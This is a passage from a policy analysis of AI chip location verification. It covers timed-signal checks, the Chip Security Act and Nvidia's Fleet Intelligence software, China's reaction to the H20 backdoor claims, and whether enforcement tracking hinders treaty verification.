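A rule based on typical internet delays would be less secure than one based on these physical limits. Typical delays are longer because ordinary traffic takes detours and waits in queues. If replies from southern China usually took 50 ms, for example, an operator might treat anything under 40 ms as safe. IAPS warns that an adversary could beat such a rule with "dark fibre", a private line without the usual congestion and detours. Dark fibre can't beat the 26 ms limit, which already assumes a perfect cable.

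Singapore is an easy case because it is far from China. If a data centre were 150 km from the Chinese border, even a server right beside it would need a reply within 1.5 ms to rule out China, or within 1 ms on the stricter test. The reply time includes the time the chip spends signing, and each extra millisecond adds at least 100 km to the possible distance. The operator therefore needs servers close to the chips and a chip that answers quickly. IAPS estimates that such methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km and says that deciding where to place the servers is not trivial.

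GPS can be accurate to within a few metres, but it relies on the chip to report its own position. IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake GPS signals, and that genuine signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. This doesn't reveal where they are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid notice.

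### Reading the reply

A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that only the chip holds its key. A late reply proves little, because network congestion, a poor route or a deliberate delay by the owner can cause one even when the chip is nearby.

An owner can always make a chip seem farther from a server than it is by delaying its replies, but can never make it seem closer. IAPS therefore distinguishes between locating a chip that could be anywhere and showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country. Delays can badly distort a position calculated from several servers, but they don't help a smuggler show that a chip is outside a forbidden country. An honest owner with a good connection to a nearby server can show this easily.

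A missing reply is even harder to interpret. The chip may be in China, or it may be switched off, broken, behind a firewall or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Avellar points out that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers divert them on the route Grunewald describes. The first sign of a theft would often be that a chip never came online, and by then the shell company might have closed.

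A sudden change in a chip's usual delay can also suggest that someone has moved it, for example if a chip that has answered in 4 ms for months starts taking 30 ms. IAPS concedes that a change in the data centre's connections could have the same effect, so a changed delay justifies little more than an enquiry.

A more serious weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A smuggler could then put the key on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Extracting thousands of keys is probably too much trouble for most smugglers, but it would be a much smaller obstacle for a government. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised previously fingerprinted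 chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

Even a perfect location check would miss the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough recent evaluation of location verification methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It assesses each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The methods include timed signals, other electronic ways of locating a chip, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video or by mailing the chip in.

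CSET prefers a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It considers timed signals more robust than any other method except physical inspections, and cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. Avellar reaches much the same conclusion. Site visits work well but take a lot of labour, so they suit high-risk exports best. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

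CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The 2024 IAPS paper expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is less than 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for 2027.

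Investigating alarms could easily cost more than running the verification servers. If the system covered a million exported chips and 1% failed to answer in a given month, someone would have to account for 10,000 chips. Many would share a server or a building and have the same innocent explanation, but an agency that already struggles with its inspections could still fall behind quickly.

CSET expects location verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that it has significant shortcomings, which limit its net value and have received too little attention. This is more cautious than much of the advocacy for tracking. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* sets out the supporters' reasonable reply that an imperfect check can still raise a smuggler's chance of getting caught. Nobody knows by how much, because no such system has been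 run against real smugglers at scale.

CSET advises regulators to let companies choose their own methods at first. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or continue to let companies choose.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering such a requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covered chips under entry 3A090 of the control list and products under a related entry, 4A090. Each would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, such as software that authenticates the chip or periodic check-ins with a server.

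The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a slower and looser version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the new text and compares its deadlines with the old ones:

| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting to BIS | Within 180 days | Within one year |
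| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms after the study | "Shall" | "May", within two years of the study |

If the March version became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and any stronger ones by December 2030, though the Commerce Department could move faster.

Under the committee version, a security mechanism can be a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure, or a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. The Commerce Department decides what to require, so the law could produce anything from a worldwide network of timed signals to scheduled stocktaking. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, and that an owner who knows the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The criticism is fair, but the department could require surprise visits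 in its rules.

The bill includes audits partly to cover data centres that stay off the internet. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are.

The reporting duty in the March version may matter more than the deadlines. CSIS describes the original bill as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The March version requires a report whenever a mechanism fails, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A chip that doesn't respond would therefore eventually have to be reported. This closes a loophole, since a smuggler could otherwise disconnect the chip, but BIS would also receive reports about many broken and unplugged chips.

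BIS might not have a full list to check the reports against. The March version allows the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip but does not require it to. Rehman thinks it should, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause under which nobody may read the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". BIS therefore could not cite the Act as its reason for demanding a kill switch, but the clause does not stop Nvidia from adding one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in another law. The Fund's statement that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches is stronger than the clause supports.

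The Act has come close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills.

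As of 4 December, there was an agreement to include the Act in the defence package, but it was not law. Negotiators had yet to release the final text, which may differ from the March version. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that companies may still be able to comply without timing signals.

### Nvidia's software and the dispute over feasibility

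Nvidia itself has started to require some tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out its chips) outside the United States. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and its records feed into BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

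This will probably help most with companies that have a business to protect. A neocloud that stops reporting risks its relationship with its only important supplier. A shell company set up to buy one shipment has no such relationship to lose, and it might not call itself a cloud company.

Nvidia's announcement also weakens the industry's main argument against the Act. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of their feasibility. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Hoefer (2025), an early critic, had argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the bill was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good.

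Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an article published on 12 November 2026, that the company's representatives reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his account and notes his admission that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

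Foster is on one side of the dispute, but independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed with him that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The method can use the signing key already in the H100, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s using ordinary Google Cloud servers. By one IAPS estimate, a full rollout could take as little as six months, whereas major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years.

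The two sides are partly arguing about different systems. Timing a chip's replies is clearly feasible when its owner cooperates. Getting a reliable answer is much harder when the owner has had months and good engineers to tamper with the chip, and "untested" is still a fair description of that case. The March bill seems to require only a system that works with cooperative owners, because it limits the initial requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

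### Who runs the system

Whoever operates the landmark servers decides which replies count as suspicious. Nvidia is an obvious candidate because it already runs Fleet Intelligence, but it would be judging its own customers and could lose sales if it found diversion. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark and reporting servers to avoid such conflicts of interest. Avellar notes that BIS has no accreditation system for outside auditors and would first have to create something similar.

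Location verification uses the chips' existing attestation keys, which Nvidia vouches for. BIS can reasonably accept Nvidia's assurance for catching smugglers, because Nvidia would face penalties for helping a customer fake a location.

A timed signal alone gives the server the chip's identity, network address and response time, but nothing about the chip's workload. IAPS presents the method as a way for owners to make claims that others can check, and says it would not allow invasive monitoring without the owners' involvement. Fleet Intelligence collects more because its original purpose was to monitor performance. How much an owner reveals therefore depends on which software the rules require and how much of its output reaches BIS.

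Someone also has to know where each chip is supposed to be. CSET would have a single body track this, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. That body would keep track of a chip's intended location even after several resales and report any chip that turned up elsewhere. If each seller tracked only its own customers, the records would stop at the shell company that bought the chip.

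After an alarm, BIS would investigate and, ideally, send an inspector. It could penalise the exporter or put the buyer on the Entity List, but it would be unlikely to recover a chip already in China. The IAPS paper mentions stronger responses that future chips might allow, such as disabling a chip whose location nobody can verify or slowing its links to other chips. The Chip Security Act does not require either. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

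## China's reaction to chip tracking and its effect on treaty proposals

In the summer of 2025, long before any American plan to track chips was close to becoming law, Chinese regulators demanded that Nvidia explain possible backdoors in the H20, the weakened chip it had designed for China. They cited calls in Congress for chip tracking. A future treaty might ask China to accept chips that report to outsiders much as tracked chips would. If Beijing has come to see all such features as tools of American enforcement, it may refuse them no matter what it gets in return.

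### The H20 dispute

The Chip Security Act got little media attention when Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, according to Asia Times. Nvidia could not sell its H20 chip to China then because the Trump administration had stopped sales in April. The administration let sales resume in July, after talks in which China agreed to ship rare earths again. China's commerce ministry denied that it had asked for the H20.

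About a week after news of the reversal, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning on WeChat about foreign chips, devices and software. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) dates the warning to 21 July, while Schneider and Zhang's *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?* dates it to 15 July. The ministry warned that manufacturers might build in backdoors and use them to switch on cameras and microphones, or to collect data and send it back. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The passages that Geopolitechs quotes do not mention location tracking or the American bill.

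A senator had already proposed chip tracking when the White House published its AI Action Plan in late July. The plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and submit evidence. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. That might mean only that Nvidia knows how to build these functions, and the regulator's statement included no evidence that any H20 contained them.

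A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs estimates that a company would likely be fined no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is small compared with the $3.6 billion or so that Nvidia's latest order of 300,000 H20s was worth. The serious threat was a formal cybersecurity review. After Micron, an American memory maker, failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products from their supply chains, and other Chinese companies became wary of it.

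Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. The company soon published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also addressed the American "pundits and policymakers" who wanted kill switches. It compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The device used strong encryption, but the government could obtain a copy of each chip's key and read the messages. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system, and its existence made users doubt the security of their equipment. Nvidia argued that any built-in control would give hackers the same kind of single weak point to attack.

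Chinese state media were not satisfied, and the *People's Daily* asked Nvidia for "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). On the weekend of 9–10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published a widely shared post attacking the H20. According to Schneider and Zhang's summary, the post described possible hardware backdoors, such as altered start-up firmware or a shutdown triggered by physical conditions, and warned that updates to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, could introduce hidden vulnerabilities.

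Much of the article was about the H20's performance and efficiency, not security. It described the chip as too weak to train models with a trillion parameters, and as wasteful because it delivered 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for other advanced chips. Chinese authorities also called in ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain why they relied on the H20, according to Durdu's *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

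On 13 August, Reuters reported that American authorities had been hiding location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. The report, quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, relied on two people with direct knowledge and said the trackers targeted shipments at high risk of diversion. Five people in the server trade also told Reuters they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers. Reuters could not establish how common the practice was. Nvidia replied that it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

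These trackers were shipped with the servers, and Reuters did not report any inside a chip. Even Schneider and Zhang, who follow Chinese technology closely, wrote that officials had put trackers "into some high-end chips", and they joked that China's security apparatus had been onto something.

The trackers gave Beijing its best reason for suspicion in the dispute, because American agents had apparently tampered with shipments in secret. The magazine Reason points out that agents with a warrant can do this without the company's knowledge, so even an honest denial from Nvidia can't prove that a shipment has no tracker. Chinese commentators were already worried about the supply chain. Asia Times relays a warning, attributed to Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, that someone could implant malicious code while a chip is being made, packaged or tested.

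Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecoms industry association, told China Daily that the trackers would deepen Chinese companies' distrust of firms like Nvidia. Durdu instead saw the trackers as proof that the United States could enforce its controls without putting surveillance into the chip itself.

### Chinese reactions in 2026

By early 2026 the debate in China had moved on to the more powerful H200. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, some commentators wanted the chips to speed up Chinese AI, while others feared renewed dependence on American suppliers. The second group cited the H20, which Washington had approved before withdrawing its approval. Their concern applies even to chips without a backdoor, since the United States can cut off future supplies by refusing licences.

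The Fudan University analysis of March 2026 treats location verification as a problem of jurisdiction. It discusses a draft BIS rule, since withdrawn, that might have made location checks a condition for buying even small numbers of chips without a licence. A buyer whose chips left their approved site could have lost that exemption. The Fudan scholars also object that the draft's reviews would have been "largely one-way", because foreign companies would have disclosed their business to Washington and received no such disclosure in return.

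Chinese officials made similar complaints for the rest of the year:

- In June a reporter asked the commerce ministry about American moves to close "loopholes" in the chip controls. 黄 and 谢 (2026), in *商务部回应美所谓封堵芯片“监管漏洞”等热点问题*, report that its spokesperson, He Yongqian, accused the United States of abusing export controls in the name of national security.
- In July the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the plan to add three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. The embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, told Chow that the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.
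- In November the foreign ministry condemned the new American rule on remote access to chips. According to 凤凰网's *外交部回应美国升级芯片出口管制* (2026), from the Phoenix news site, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction".

None of these reported remarks mentions backdoors or tracking. The embassy's omission is the most informative, because it was responding to a package that contained a tracking requirement. The backdoor complaint may have become less urgent once the H20 was no longer the main issue, or diplomats may leave such matters to the security agencies.

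The Chinese technology press still took an interest. On 13 November the news site 快科技 covered Representative Bill Foster's planned licensing bill for advanced chips in *芯片装追踪说关就关！美议员逼宫英伟达* (2026), a headline that means roughly "Chips fitted with trackers, switched off at will". The article is more careful than its headline. It explains that current tracking can show where a chip is but cannot stop anyone using it, and that Foster's proposal would also lock chips that are unlicensed or in an embargoed place.

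### Did the tracking proposals cause the dispute?

The argument that export enforcement taints treaty verification can be set out as a chain:

1. Beijing learns that Washington wants exported chips to report their location.
2. It concludes that any feature that lets a chip report to outsiders is a backdoor.
3. It therefore rejects such features in an agreement as well, even if American chips would report to China in return.

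There is solid evidence that the tracking proposals contributed to China's reaction, because the country's cyberspace regulator cited them. Geopolitechs considers this the main difference from earlier Chinese actions against American chipmakers. CSIS describes the H20 affair as an early example of how embedded security features can provoke a backlash. That is slightly inaccurate, because a proposal and claims from unnamed experts were enough to provoke this one, and nobody has shown that the H20 contained such features.

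But Beijing may have cited tracking as a pretext for getting companies to buy Chinese chips. That would explain why the Yuyuan Tantian article discussed speed and electricity, which would be odd topics for a security warning but make sense as sales arguments for Huawei. American officials had made the H20 an easy target by saying publicly that it was not advanced and that selling it would slow Huawei's growth. One Chinese data-centre operator said at the time that buying H20s when domestic alternatives existed had become "politically incorrect". Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also argues that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

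China may also have wanted something to bargain with. American and Chinese negotiators met in Sweden on 28 and 29 July, and the regulator summoned Nvidia two days later. Tilly Zhang, an analyst quoted in The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips*, thought China could now do without Nvidia's chips and so could easily use them in negotiations. Schneider and Zhang suggest that if China treated the H20 as unwanted, its diplomats would not have to make concessions for it and could save them for something more valuable, such as high-bandwidth memory. They also suggest that the security agencies may have been pushing Nvidia to lobby against tracking bills in Washington. If so, the bill mattered, and the pressure partly worked, because Nvidia published a forceful case against built-in controls within days.

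The third alternative is that China distrusted foreign hardware long before anyone proposed the Chip Security Act. Its objections to foreign security chips go back to about 1999, and Intel's partnership to build processors with Chinese monitors began in 2016. The most useful comparison is Micron, which failed a Chinese regulatory review in 2023, two years before the Act, over the risk of vulnerabilities in ordinary memory products. A Chinese cybersecurity association with official backing later called for a review of Intel.

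The timing fits all of these explanations better than a simple reaction to the bill. The summons came twelve weeks after the bill was introduced, but only about two weeks after H20 sales resumed. If tracking had been the main concern, the regulator could have acted in May, when many H20s were already running in China. The AI Action Plan complicates this, because it came out about a week before the summons and made tracking much more likely.

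Schneider and Zhang think that Beijing must have approved the criticism at a level above any single ministry, and that each ministry had its own reasons to join in. This seems right. The intelligence agency's fear was probably sincere, the industrial planners had an obvious interest in encouraging it, and the tracking proposals gave both a public justification from Washington. If so, the proposals intensified the dispute and made it easier for Beijing to justify, but a similar dispute would probably have happened without them.

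### Is every reporting feature a backdoor?

The second link is the claim that Beijing regards all reporting features as backdoors. The regulator's statement gives this some support, because in it the regulator asked about tracking and remote shutdown together, under the heading of backdoors. Some Chinese commentary went further. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued that a backdoor could technically be added to Nvidia's chips because they have private areas of encrypted data. If these are the protected areas where a chip keeps its secret keys, the same argument would apply to every chip capable of attestation.

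American supporters of tracking reply that it needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, and argues that timed location checks would be open and run through channels that Nvidia's customers already use. The checks would show a chip's location to within about 50 miles, but nothing about the models or data on it. A chip that failed a check would keep working. The Fund also rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip, because location software would need no new hardware and could not decrypt anything.

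This reply is correct about the technology. A chip that signs a random number and sends it back gives nobody control over the chip. The Clipper comparison fits a kill switch much better than it fits a timed response.

The reply is less convincing from Beijing's position, partly because the two sides use "backdoor" differently. For the Fund, a backdoor has to be secret. The Ministry of State Security's warning, as Geopolitechs translates it, was about foreign manufacturers being able to control a device or make it send data back to them. Even a publicly documented location check could fall within that warning if it reports to an American company.

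The Fund's argument is also weak on consent. To show that tracking is harmless, it quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but it omits the word "optional", which comes just before the quoted words in Nvidia's post. A check required by law is not optional, and an owner who switched it off would risk being reported to BIS. Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence software mandatory for some foreign cloud companies. That software is not a backdoor by any ordinary definition, but a Chinese official could fairly point out that it no longer meets the test Nvidia set in 2025.

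The promise that there will be no kill switch also depends on what Washington does next. Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which is the harmless version, but he is already planning a licence check, which is the version Beijing says it fears. Even without a new law, a chip's owner has to trust that the next firmware update won't add a shutdown function. This is the best point in the Yuyuan Tantian article, but it applies to any chip whose maker controls the updates, with or without tracking.

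There is good evidence against the strong form of the second link. China builds reporting features into its own hardware, as in its trusted cryptography module and Huawei's work on confidential computing, so Beijing can't believe that a chip is unsafe merely because it reports on itself. It appears to object when a foreign company, answerable to a foreign government, controls the keys and receives the reports. American officials have raised the same kind of objection to Huawei's equipment for years.

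Some Chinese experts also described assurances that might satisfy them, and inspectors under a treaty would want much the same ones. Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* summarises the experts' views from a Taiwanese news report. Guo Tao, an AI expert, thought Nvidia might have to open its technical documents to outside auditors or get an international authority's endorsement. Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, said trust would require technical audits, code reviews or third-party verification.

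Guo and Wang were discussing how Nvidia could prove that a chip has no hidden functions. A chip could pass that audit because it does not report to anyone, so their comments are little evidence of whether China would accept a chip that openly reports to someone. The comments do show that outside inspection of an American chip is a respectable idea in China, which is still useful to a negotiator.

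So the second link holds only in a narrower form, which is that Beijing treats reporting features as backdoors when Americans control them. That is a problem for a treaty built on Nvidia's existing attestation system, because Nvidia certifies the keys and signs the firmware. It is much less of a problem for a design in which China holds some of the keys.

### Shared authors and shared hardware

A Chinese analyst who suspected that treaty verification was export enforcement under another name would find some support in the published research. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, argued for security features on AI chips as a way to help enforce export controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it in 2024. The IAPS paper on location verification, from the same year, also based its case on export enforcement. In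 2025 Aarne also co-wrote, with James Petrie, the report on how FlexHEG devices could support international agreements.

One researcher made the case for using chip tracking to enforce export controls, then proposed treaty hardware the following year. The overlap is innocent, since few people understand both AI chips and arms control, and someone who has worked out how a chip can prove its location will naturally ask what else it could prove. The FlexHEG proposals also differ from the enforcement proposals in ways that matter to China, since they would publish the design and let both sides inspect it. But a suspicious reader in Beijing might still distrust the treaty hardware because of the overlap.

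Chip tracking and treaty verification overlap more in technology than in authorship. Both need a key that the owner cannot copy, firmware that the owner cannot replace undetected, and a way for outsiders to check a signed message. A treaty could include a location check, because each side would want to know that declared chips had stayed in declared data centres. Records of where exported chips went could serve both purposes, as Rehman hopes.

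Using chip tracking to enforce export controls could also help treaty verification. Enforcement gives companies and governments a reason to pay for large trials now, whereas a treaty might be many years away. Those trials could reveal problems that treaty designers would need to know about, such as thousands of false alarms every month. But the records would come from a system built to keep chips away from China, and American groups say so openly. CSET introduces its evaluation of location verification by describing export controls as a way to stop adversaries from developing advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lists the loss of China's "smuggling pipeline" among the benefits. Chinese officials would therefore learn about a useful verification method from documents that describe their country as its target.

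It isn't established that they have used such documents as evidence of backdoors. The cyberspace regulator did not name its American experts, who could be think-tank researchers, Foster or somebody else. The summaries of the Yuyuan Tantian article by Reuters and by Schneider and Zhang mention no American report on chip security. The closest example is Durdu's claim that American AI chips may already contain features for "license locking, usage monitoring, and other usage restrictions", the kinds of functions that American papers on chip governance discuss. She attributes this to "U.S. intelligence insights" and names no report. If her source was a policy paper, somebody turned a proposal for future chips into a claim about existing ones.

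Chinese scholars follow the organisations involved. The Fudan analysis quotes researchers at both IAPS and CNAS on whether the United States should sell H200s to China, though not on backdoors. These scholars very likely also know the organisations' work on tracking, but that is far from showing that the work prompted the summons.

### From a trade dispute to an agreement

The third link, from distrust of tracking to rejection of a treaty, has the weakest support. The Chinese statements about the H20 and the later export rules all concern unilateral US actions toward China. They don't address an agreement under which American chips would also report to China. Concluding from them that Beijing would refuse such an agreement assumes that its objection to one-sided monitoring also applies to mutual monitoring.

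A state can come to accept in a treaty the kind of access it once called espionage, though the Soviet Union did so only after 32 years and under very different leadership. In 1955 Soviet leaders dismissed President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual surveillance flights as a scheme for spying. In 1987 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that allowed American inspectors onto its missile bases.

The Fudan scholars' complaint about one-way transparency suggests that some Chinese objections might weaken if information flowed in both directions. But their complaint was about American scrutiny of commercial data centres. China would be more reluctant to reveal where its military or intelligence services do their computing. That reluctance would exist even without US efforts to track smuggled chips, and mutual reporting would not remove it.

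The tracking dispute could still make an agreement harder to reach. The Ministry of State Security and the cyberspace regulator would presumably both advise on any treaty that put foreign security features into Chinese data centres. Both have warned the public about backdoors in foreign chips, and the regulator has linked that danger to American tracking. Officials who later recommended a similar feature would have to explain the difference to their superiors, and a rival ministry or a domestic chip seller could cite the earlier warnings against them. This need not prevent an agreement, but Chinese negotiators would probably ask for more proof and take longer to be satisfied.

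The hidden trackers may do more lasting harm than the bill. Beijing can read in a public law what a feature is supposed to do, and engineers can check whether it does anything else. The trackers showed that American agencies were willing to act secretly on hardware in transit, possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would need to be sure that nobody had altered a verification device between the factory and the data centre, and American negotiators could not reassure them by citing Nvidia's reputation.

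Enforcement tracking has probably made China somewhat less willing to accept treaty verification, but it is unlikely to be the deciding factor. If Congress dropped the Chip Security Act, China would still have to worry about who holds Nvidia's keys, who writes its firmware and whether the chip design has a hidden flaw. China had these concerns about foreign hardware well before 2025.

This could change if Washington uses the features for more than finding smuggled chips. So far, Beijing has based its warnings about remote shutdown on proposals and anonymous experts. If an American licence server switched off chips in a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials would have an actual case to cite, and it would be very hard to persuade them that a similar device was safe because a treaty described it differently.

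## Offering the same features, or chip access, under an agreement

The timed location check that BIS wants for catching smugglers could also support an agreement that lets outsiders monitor both American and Chinese data centres. Washington could offer China something in return for its consent, most obviously the chips it now withholds. Both ideas reuse parts of the export-control system and share some of its problems.

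### The same check under two sets of rules

The table compares the tracking expected from the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software with a location check under a treaty. No such treaty exists, so the treaty column combines what researchers propose with what the two governments would probably demand. A difference counts as technical if an engineer could confirm it by examining the equipment, and as a promise otherwise.

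| Question | Export enforcement | Treaty | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents? | Congress or Nvidia sets the rule, and buyers accept it or go without | Both governments, and either can withdraw | Promise |
| Whose chips are checked? | American chips abroad | Declared chips in both countries, including Huawei's | Promise, though Ascends would need a suitable signing key |
| Who holds the keys? | Nvidia certifies the chips' keys and signs the firmware | Both sides keep lists of the keys and sign updates | Technical |
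| Who gets the data? | The seller or a contractor, which reports to BIS | A joint body and both governments | Technical if the servers send every reply to both sides at once |
| Is the design open? | Some software is, but the chip's firmware is not | Security module, firmware and server software are public | Technical |
| What follows an alarm? | BIS investigates and may punish the exporter or buyer | A joint inquiry, then a visit | Promise |
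| Can anyone disable a chip? | The Act does not require it, but a planned bill would require a licence to operate | Depends on the design | Technical if both sides can read the firmware and must sign updates |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, so their consent is limited. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project. A buyer can therefore read the code that collects the data, but still has to trust the closed firmware underneath. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) tells Chinese readers that the tool is neither a built-in GPS tracker nor a remote shutdown system. It adds that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or whether it covers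 chips already installed.

Some treaty proposals go further than the Act on disabling chips. In a FlexHEG, the added processor would block forbidden computations and make the chip inoperable if someone tampered with it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, want this because they think punishment after the fact could come too late. They would publish the whole design and require a quorum of the parties to change the rules. A Chinese official who fears a kill switch would still fear this device more than a location check, and would have to be satisfied that Washington could never control the quorum.

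### A joint system for declared data centres

Suppose each country declares 50 large AI data centres, and a joint body puts one American and one Chinese timing server beside each. The servers time the chips' signed replies and copy every result to both governments. Researchers estimate that each server in the enforcement version would cost $25,000 a year. At that rate, the 200 servers would cost $5 million a year.

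The joint body would need more precise locations than BIS does. BIS mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China, whereas the joint body would want to know that it is still in the declared building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Such a check alone could not distinguish Huawei's site in Horinger from a secret one ten miles away.

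A government cheating on a treaty would also be better equipped than a smuggler. Export enforcement assumes that a chip's owner might be a smuggler but that Nvidia is honest. Under a treaty, the owner, the chipmaker and the government might all be working together. The United States could have Nvidia certify keys for ordinary computers at a declared site and move the real chips elsewhere, and China could do the same with Huawei.

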